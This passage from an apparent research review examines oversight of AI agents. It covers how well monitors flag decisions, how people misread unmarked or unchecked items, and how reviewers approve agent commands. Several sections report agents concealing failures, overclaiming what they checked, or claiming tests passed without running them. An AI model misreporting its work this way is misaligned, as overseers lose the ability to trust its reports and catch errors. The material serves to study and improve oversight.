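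A monitor also has to recognise when there is nothing to raise. The researchers tested three monitors on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not.

| Monitor, with the graph | Alerts when there was a decision to raise | Alerts when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna detected nearly everything because it raised an alert almost every time. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but its alerts could still be mostly false in ordinary use. Suppose one session in ten contains a decision worth raising. In 100 sessions, GLM-5.3 would raise about 5 correct alerts (54% of 10) and 14 false ones (16% of 90), so about a quarter of its alerts would be right. It would also miss nearly half the decisions worth raising.

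A more complete trace would not have prevented these errors. Whenever a monitor failed on FeedbackTrace in the main test, it had received the relevant events but misjudged what mattered.

Even so, prompting an agent to inspect the evidence can correct a specific claim. In one of the researchers' case studies, an agent checked a connection to an outside service four times and reported that it worked, but the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. When the researchers repeated the task with a review procedure that made the agent inspect its records before reporting, the agent found that it had made no live requests and wrote that the connection was still unverified. They ran the task only once with the procedure and once without it, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

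### Do prompts or training make disclosure more accurate?

The OverclaimBench prompts already asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, so asking for a coverage statement is not enough. More explicit instructions reduce concealment but don't eliminate it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks that they could not complete as requested, for instance because the tool for reading a file was broken. When they told three models from 2025 not to guess and to report any problem, the share of runs in which the agent concealed the problem fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5, and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2.

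Guo and colleagues also found that agents concealed more often when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. Without that requirement, DeepSeek's concealment rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. A form for reporting checks may therefore need an option for a check that failed or never ran.

But a form the agent fills in is not an independent source. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, studied a scenario in which a tool accepts a query but never returns the results, and the agent may answer from an older, narrower query instead. In earlier work by Huang and co-authors, the instruction "Be honest in your response." increased disclosure in most of eight scenarios but had a different effect in this one. Rocchia added a structured record with a section for listing open items or declaring that none remained, and, as the title indicates,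 the record mirrored the agent's prose.

The evidence on training is weaker. After its o3 model made false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure honestly. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never concealed its failure to download a document that did not exist, but it concealed a broken file-reading tool in 62.5% of runs. Smyth and colleagues report that the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Neither study compared the same model with and without the training, so the training may still have helped. The results suggest that honesty about impossible tasks doesn't fully carry over to tasks that are possible but long. Yang and colleagues propose scoring a report's accuracy separately from the success of the work, but they have not tested whether training on such a score would make reports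 more accurate.

### What a program can compute from the trace

Prompts and training leave many errors in the agent's account of what it checked, so the coverage figures shown to an approver should come from the trace wherever possible. The table sorts the statements that the shop's manager might want to rely on.

| Statement | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The agent ran steps 1 to 8 on Monday's copy, and no command returned an error | A program that reads the trace |
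| The email, the deletion and the repair script never ran | A program, if the trace covers every tool and subagent |
| The commands in Thursday's plan are the ones the agent rehearsed | A program that compares the two sets of commands |
| The old database has the same columns as on Monday | A program that compares the copy with the live database |
| The agent looked for faults in the text of steps 9 and 10 | The agent's word, unless it used a separate checking tool |
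| The agent skipped the email because it had no safe way to test it | The agent's word |
| Equal record counts are a good enough test of the migration | A person's judgement |
| The list of requirements is complete | A person who knows the shop |

A matching command is not enough to support a claim about results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim such as "all tests pass" to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if no such action exists. In one session, an agent made this claim after only searching the test files, without running them. A program can detect that the tests were never run, but judging whether an existing test supports a broader claim, such as "the migration works", requires interpretation.

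Language models can do some of this interpretation, with uneven results. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with an older, smaller model, which accepted 67% of a sample of claims, while a person reading the same traces accepted 36%. No such checker can judge some claims, because the trace lacks the necessary facts. For this reason, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected.

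A trace also can't show how carefully an agent read something. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without noting the change, and certified the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The trace would show that the model had received the whole file.

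The same problem affects steps 9 and 10 of the shop's plan. The agent wrote those commands, so it had their text in its context whether or not it looked for mistakes. A program can confirm from the trace that the agent rehearsed eight of the twelve steps, but the higher count of ten relies on the agent's own account.

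## What do people infer about the parts nobody checked?

Even if the shop's manager receives an accurate record of every check, it will be blank for the email and the deletion, and the manager must decide what the blanks mean. Most of the evidence on how people interpret such blanks comes from experiments with news headlines, lists of car faults and breast scans rather than AI agents. Across those experiments, people made three different errors: they took a missing warning as a sign of approval, underestimated how likely causes were when a list left them out, and looked less carefully at whatever a tool had not marked.

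### A missing warning read as approval

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began tagging false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of posts, so an untagged story may have passed a check or may never have had one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether tags on some stories make readers believe the untagged ones more, which is the effect named in their paper's title, *The Implied Truth Effect*.

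In Study 1, 5,271 US residents recruited online rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated. One group saw no tags, and the other saw the "disputed" tag on six of the 12 fabricated headlines. In Study 2, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media decided whether they would share each of 32 headlines. The warning this time was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones.

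| Measure | Headline | No tags | Warnings only | Warnings and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: perceived accuracy, from 0 to 1 | False, with warning | 0.220 | 0.187 | |
| | False, unmarked | 0.220 | 0.229 | |
| | True, unmarked | 0.530 | 0.542 | |
| Study 2: would consider sharing | False, with warning | 29.8% | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| | False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| | True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
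| | True, stamped "TRUE" | 40.9% | | 46.0% |

The effect in Study 1 was only about one hundredth of the scale, perhaps because many participants overlooked or ignored what the small grey tag meant. It was much larger in Study 2, where the stamps were hard to miss. In both studies, it was roughly a third as large as the drop in belief or sharing that the warnings caused.

The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect and slightly reversed it. They also changed what people inferred from an unmarked headline. In Study 2, 38.3% of participants who saw only warnings believed that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps.

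Participants in the warnings-only group were right, on average, to trust the unmarked headlines more. The instructions told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and would leave the true ones unmarked. Of the 20 unmarked headlines they saw, 16 were true, so an unmarked headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for the whole set. But participants also gave this extra trust to the four unmarked headlines that were false.

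Partial marking can therefore do more harm than good. In Study 2, a warning reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while a missing warning raised it by 6.4 points. If fact-checkers mark fewer than about a third of false headlines (6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4) = 32%), people become more willing to share false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues add that the effect may be smaller if readers know that most headlines go unchecked.

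### The same inference about plan steps

Pennycook and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. A missing warning is weak evidence that an item is sound, because a check would have caught some of the faulty ones.

The rule works the same way for an agent's plan. Suppose that 90% of an agent's steps are sound. A check examines half of all steps, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the faults in the steps it examines. It never flags a sound step, and the approver's screen marks only the faults it finds. Out of 1,000 steps:

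| Result | Sound steps | Faulty steps | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, fault found | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Checked, no fault found | 450 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Not checked | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| All steps without a mark | 900 | 60 | 93.75% |

The last row is what Bayes' rule gives an approver who sees an unmarked step and knows that the check reaches only half of them:

P(sound | no mark) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)) = 0.9375

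An approver who wrongly thinks the check examined every step replaces the 0.5 with 1 and arrives at 97.8%. An approver who knows that nobody checked this step should stay at 90%. False alarms have little effect on the result. If the check also flagged 10% of the sound steps it examined, the 93.75% would fall only to 93.4%.

An approver who mistakenly thinks an unchecked step is 97.8% likely to be sound, rather than 90%, puts the chance of a fault at 2.2% instead of 10%. That underestimates the risk more than fourfold. For two unchecked steps, such as the shop's email and deletion, the chance that at least one is faulty is 19% if faults are independent, but the mistaken approver would put it at 4.3%.

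A better check makes this mistake worse. If the check caught 95% of faults instead of 80%, an approver who believed it had examined everything would put the chance of a fault in an unchecked step at about 0.6%, when the actual chance would still be 10%.

The table also explains why the "TRUE" stamps worked. The 93.75% figure is accurate for all the unmarked steps combined, but not for either the 460 that passed or the 500 that nobody examined. Marking the passes separates the two groups, so the approver no longer has to guess whether a blank step passed or was never examined.

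The agent did not skip checks at random, so assuming that it did is too favorable to the shop. The email and the deletion went unchecked because they were hard to test. If steps of that kind are sound only 80% of the time, learning that nobody checked a step should lower an approver's confidence in it to 80%. Participants in Study 2 who saw both stamps moved in this direction, sharing unmarked headlines less often than the group that saw no tags. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that participants also considered things other than accuracy, such as what friends would think of a shared story.

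### Labels that answer a different question

A study of labels for AI-generated images found a related side effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people rated news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims shown with them. But it also increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images, which had no label, and reduced belief in true claims shown with labelled images.

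Participants seem to have used the AI label as a shortcut for judging truth, but the label shows only an image's origin. A real photograph can illustrate a lie, so inferring truth from a missing label is less reasonable here than in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, where the missing tag did carry some information about truth.

"Rehearsed" could mislead the shop's manager in the same way. A hurried reader may think it means that step 4 does what the shop wants, even though the step also copies the erased customers' records.

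Researchers distinguish labels that describe how something came about from labels that warn of harm. "Not rehearsed" is a label of the first kind, and "will destroy the delivery notes" is one of the second. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews this work and reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label saying only that a post came from AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. In the same review, labels that warned of harm, with or without the origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

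### Causes missing from the list

The vouchers and the repair script raise a different problem. They do not appear among the shop's twelve steps, so there is no blank beside them for the manager to misread.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people respond to such omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The full tree in this study, for a car that would not start, had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus one for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 delayed trips and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

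Some participants received a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
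| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches that remained. Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed.

The instructions warned participants that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this general warning and a catch-all category were not enough to correct their estimates.

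The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. Working from the same shortened tree, they moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust completely.

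A second experiment by the same team is closer to an approval decision. People who saw a shortened tree judged a car less likely overall to fail to start than people who saw the full tree did. Similarly, a plan whose list of effects leaves out the vouchers may look safer as a whole than one that includes them, even though both would do the same things.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. If the shop's agent listed loading the records as forty steps, the coverage figure would rise, and the manager's concern might also shift towards this part of the plan, which somebody had already rehearsed.

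Psychologists later disagreed about why people neglect missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge how common a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and the listed causes come to mind first.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they may count a missing cause under one of the branches that remain.
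- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree would have included every important cause.

The experiment varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed how participants thought of causes and sorted them into categories. In the results, availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity sometimes added to the problem.

If credibility were the main explanation for the shop manager's error, the error would resemble the one about untagged headlines, and the manager could correct it after learning that the agent had drawn up the list in a hurry. If the main explanation is availability, the manager may know that the list is incomplete and still not think of the marketing service.

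### Attention drawn to the marked places

An approver can make the third error even when they know exactly what a mark means. Researchers have documented this error longest in breast screening, where radiologists search mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer.

In 1998, US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection tools for mammograms, which marked suspicious areas on the image for a radiologist to review. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, their use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. But a large study by Lehman and colleagues across many screening centres found that radiologists did no better with the tools than without them.

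Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that people reading medical scans with a tool that marks possible cancers tended to miss the cancers it had failed to mark. A year later, Galletta and colleagues described a similar problem with spelling checkers, whose users overlooked mistakes that the software had not flagged. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reviews laboratory experiments that compared people working with and without a cancer-marking tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, people who had the tool missed it more often than people who did not.

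These early tools drew bright marks on the image itself. Such marks pull the eye automatically, and in some experiments they did so even after participants were told to ignore them. Patterson and Kunar therefore replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. They ran four experiments with a total of 152 university participants who had no medical training.

| Experiment | Message if the tool suspected cancer | Message if it did not |
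|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Each participant judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The tool flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. A participant who trusted "Cancer Absent" completely would have missed a third of the cancers. The message reduced the chance of cancer from 10% to about 5% (10 of 190 images), which is far from ruling it out.

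Overall, participants missed more cancers in images without an alert than in images with one. In experiments 3 and 4, where every image had a message, this gap was larger and participants missed more cancers in total. An explicit "absent" message seems to have discouraged them from searching further. Participants missed the fewest cancers in experiment 1, where images had either a definite warning or no message.

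The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers doesn't measure harm alone, because it also grows when a correct alert helps people find a cancer, and these four experiments had no group working without the tool. In experiment 2, people missed flagged cancers more often than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Comparing the experiments is more useful to a designer, because the same tool, with the same errors, led to different numbers of missed cancers depending on its messages.

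Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they looked at faces with or without a label giving the image's origin. Labelled faces drew more fixations, but each was shorter, and total viewing time did not increase. The study does not show whether a label on one item takes attention away from an unlabelled item next to it, which is what matters for a list of steps.

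### Newer AI tools in radiology

The detection tools of the early 2000s are a poor guide to current accuracy. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* cites studies in which modern AI tools read mammograms at least as well as radiologists. Some screening programmes use such a tool as a separate second reader. If it disagrees with the radiologist, another radiologist decides. Patterson and Kunar cite work by Ng and colleagues in which this arrangement matched, and sometimes outperformed, the usual reading by two people.

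People still defer to diagnostic tools, even though the tools have improved. *Black Box Warning*, a review of AI in infectious disease medicine, describes an experiment in which radiologists misclassified mammograms after a supposed AI program suggested the wrong category. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In both studies people followed a wrong suggestion, whereas the older problem was that they overlooked something the tool hadn't marked. The studies therefore don't measure how many unmarked cancers radiologists miss when they use a modern tool.

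A more accurate tool leaves fewer cancers unmarked, so total misses may fall even if readers search the unmarked areas less carefully. That trade-off is reasonable when the tool examines the whole image, but less so for the shop. Its rehearsal never covered the email, so a more accurate rehearsal would not make the email any safer.

### Where the remedies differ

If the manager assumes that a blank means a step passed its check, writing "not checked" beside the email and the deletion should correct the error. It would not help with the vouchers, which have no line of their own. The fault-tree experiments suggest that adding a line for "other effects" would help only a little, and that the manager won't give the marketing service much weight unless somebody names it.

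If the problem is attention, the manager may see and understand every label and still read the unchecked steps too quickly. The order of the review then matters more than the wording of the labels. In the laboratory studies that Patterson and Kunar review, people detected cancers best when they examined the image themselves before seeing the tool's marks. An approver could likewise read the plan before seeing the results of the checks. Telling people that a tool makes mistakes also made them rely on it less.

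The remedies can also work against each other. "TRUE" stamps corrected the misreading of unmarked headlines, but "Cancer Absent" messages were associated with more missed cancers. These results are compatible because the stamps showed which headlines nobody had checked, while the tool in the scan experiments had examined every image, so the extra messages only added reassurance, some of it false. For the shop, marking the eight rehearsed steps as passed would make the gap at steps 11 and 12 easier to see, but it might also stop the manager from asking whether step 5, which only counts records, is a good enough test.

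Naming a missing effect can also do harm. Slovic and colleagues point out that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They cite the scientists who first raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research and soon regretted it, as the public came to treat hypothetical dangers as real. A long list of conceivable side effects could lead the manager to refuse a sound plan, or to overlook the vouchers among less likely problems.

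### How closely these tasks resemble a plan

In the headline experiments, as in the plan, an unmarked item may have passed a check or never been checked. But half the headlines were false, whereas most steps in a competent agent's plan are probably sound, which leaves less room for belief to rise. Participants also judged unrelated headlines one at a time and only said what they would share, while the manager makes one decision about twelve connected steps, can ask the agent questions, and will have to deal with the consequences. The direction of the effect should carry over to plans more reliably than its size.

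Research on fault trees is the best match for effects that appear on no list. Its main measure is somewhat artificial because participants had to make the shares add up to 100, which an approver never does. The finding that a shorter tree made failure seem less likely overall does not depend on this rule, so it is the better guide to how the manager might judge an incomplete plan.

Breast screening resembles the work of an approver who sees plan after plan with nothing wrong. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and by one estimate initial screening misses 20% to 40% of cancers. Patterson and Kunar's participants saw a cancer in one image out of ten, far more often than a radiologist does, so their results may understate the problem. But a tumour can be hard to see even when you look straight at it, whereas "delete the old database" is easy to read on the twelfth line of a plan.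 Screening is more comparable to finding faults that take some searching, such as a firewall command that opens more types of connection than the delivery company needs.

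## How well do people review the plans and commands of AI agents?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that people who review the work of AI agents miss many errors. The shop's manager could miss one in three ways. The manager could approve the firewall command without reading it, or read it without understanding which connections it opens. The manager could also understand all twelve steps, feel reassured by the eight rehearsals, and never ask how the live system might behave differently from Monday's copy.

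Fewer prompts may help a manager who has stopped reading, and a plainer explanation may help one who doesn't understand firewalls, but neither would reveal the welcome vouchers. Most studies record only whether people caught an error, so it is hard to tell whether those who missed it had stopped reading, didn't understand the plan, or lacked the information they needed.

### Approving without reading

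Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving the dangerous command did not run it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

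Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline suggests that attention faded, since testers were unlikely to become worse at understanding commands during a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fading attention can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have clicked without reading, or read the command and missed the danger.

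The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, but they may have been more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In the same announcement, it made an automated approver the default on most Claude Code subscriptions and reported that the approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement gives no examples of those commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

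Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex but look harder at plans.

An approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve prompts reflexively. If one prompt in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who refused 3% of prompts at random would match the actual approval rate of 97% but catch almost none of the bad prompts. The tester experiment is stronger evidence because everyone who approved the planted command made a mistake.

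The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned the same actions to appear as single prompts or as part of a plan. A plan contains more to object to than a single prompt. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual actions, independently of one another, and rejects any plan with at least one such action. That user would reject 1 − 0.97^12, or 31%, of twelve-step plans without looking at any step more closely than in a single prompt. Users may also reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the request, which practitioners in the WAYPOINT interviews often used plans to check. The 39% therefore shows that people send plans back, but not that they notice which steps nobody has checked.

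The 97% figure covers only the requests that people saw, and many actions run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated approver. But a language model graded the sessions. Users were also not randomly assigned to manual or automated approval, so the difference may come partly from the work they were doing.

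Even people who check an agent's code carefully may pay little attention to its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code would not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the finished code.

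Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of practices that concerned them, approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not. This suggests that telling approvers about the dangers is not enough to make them review actions closely. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavy users may both encounter more incidents and face more approval prompts.

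People without a professional software background also approve actions they should question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which some of the agent's actions went beyond the user's request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants explicitly approved most of these actions, but that approving each action individually still blocked more of them than rules participants had written in advance. Prompts can therefore be a weak safeguard and still work better than an alternative.

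### Reading without understanding

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners often understood an agent through what they could see and review, such as its output, file changes and logs. They were less sure about its decisions, its use of data and other background activity. Some of this uncertainty comes from the commands themselves, because the text of a command such as `make clean` doesn't always show what it does.

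In other cases, reviewers have the information but lack the knowledge to judge it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who had used coding agents. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the agent's code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another usually trusted the agent when it used an unfamiliar software library. A third gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

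*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the change as written by a person or by AI had no statistically supported effect.

There is less evidence about plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) measured calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how good a plan is, among people using an agent as a daily assistant. Calibrated trust was much higher on low-risk tasks with good initial plans than on high-risk tasks, where every initial plan had flaws. People who trusted every plan would produce the same pattern, because their trust would be right only when the plan was good. The comparison therefore can't show whether participants examined the flawed plans but failed to understand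 them, or hardly examined them.

### Trusting the checked part and overlooking the rest

An approver who reads and understands everything on the screen can still overlook what the checks left out. The developers in the interviews described habits that make this likely. Several judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. Experiments by Oota and colleagues suggest that agents often don't follow their plans.

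Several developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because reading test results is much faster than reading code. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, as the shop's matching record counts show.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such habits as necessary adaptations by people who can't inspect everything. But one developer read and approved every line of code in serious projects. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. The interviews, from July and August 2025, show how experienced developers justify a partial review, but they don't measure how common each habit is or how many errors it lets through.

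*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when faulty code passes its checks. The study gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, which had to pass automatic checks before the participant could hand it in. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a silent defect that passed the checks, and in two it failed the checks, with a comment that identified the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

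Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | A test that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable | Also merges classes that follow each other without a break | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Build a list of who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person who attends two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
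| Add up each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund, which should total zero | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Participants were almost as confident when they failed to fix the silent defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. An approver's statement that a plan looks fine is therefore weak evidence that the plan is fine.

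Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that reviewing for longer would by itself catch more defects.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each review got:

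| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28. They relied on the required checks alone in only six tasks, so most of the misses happened even though participants had done additional checks. The largest loss was between the first two stages. Many participants reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own work, without considering which requirement the code might break. A few tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect. These misdirected reviews account for about two thirds of the 43 misses.

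In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. More tests would not have fixed this failure of understanding. Python skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Passing checks made the silent defects harder to notice because they removed the usual reason to look further. One participant ran the tests and the required checks, and wrote that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another also saw a pass, but noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested it, and found the fault.

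The experiment doesn't measure how much of the difficulty came from the passing checks. The visible failures were cruder faults, such as code that returned no result, and a comment pointed them out. Participants also had to get the code to pass before moving on. To isolate the effect of the passing checks, researchers would have to give some participants code with the same silent defects but no checks.

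Seeing a failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure is based on only six people. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. About nine in ten reviews went beyond the required checks in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checking rather than more people checking. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

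*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with an agent that uses websites. Its three studies, of 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, which displays the agent's plan, a description of every action and screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had used agents before.

One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated the price and gave an answer that looked complete. Only three participants noticed the estimate.

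In the second study, participants had to decide whether an agent's answer to a question was correct. They saw the answer with one of three kinds of summary, which the researchers had made by hand, and could also open the full record of the agent's actions.

| Summary | What it shows | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
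| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | The requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart was the least effective at exposing errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a process can seem reasonable even when one of its steps contains a mistake. However, each summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

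The third study compared the standard display with a new one built around the specification. The new display marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant actions and screenshots. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct decisions came from wrongly rejecting fewer right answers.

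Confidence rose more than accuracy. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the standard one. The green ticks may have contributed, because the display showed a tick when the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if the agent was wrong. With only 12 participants, the size of the increase is very uncertain.

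Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The shop's manager could similarly confirm in seconds that the two record counts match and think the review was thorough.

These two experiments come closest to testing whether an approver trusts the checked part of a plan and overlooks the rest, but neither isolates that failure. A participant who missed a defect might have skipped the relevant requirement, misunderstood it or never thought to test it. In the tester experiment, the danger was in the text of the prompt, so we can learn little from it about what people overlook outside the text. None of these studies compared people who saw a list of what the checks had left out with people who didn't. Pennycook and colleagues made that kind of comparison with "TRUE" stamps when they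 measured the implied truth effect.

### The evidence that reviewers say they want

Many reviewers say that passing tests would not be enough for them. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project. Each person answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

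| Answer | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| *What most often makes a change verified enough to approve?* | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
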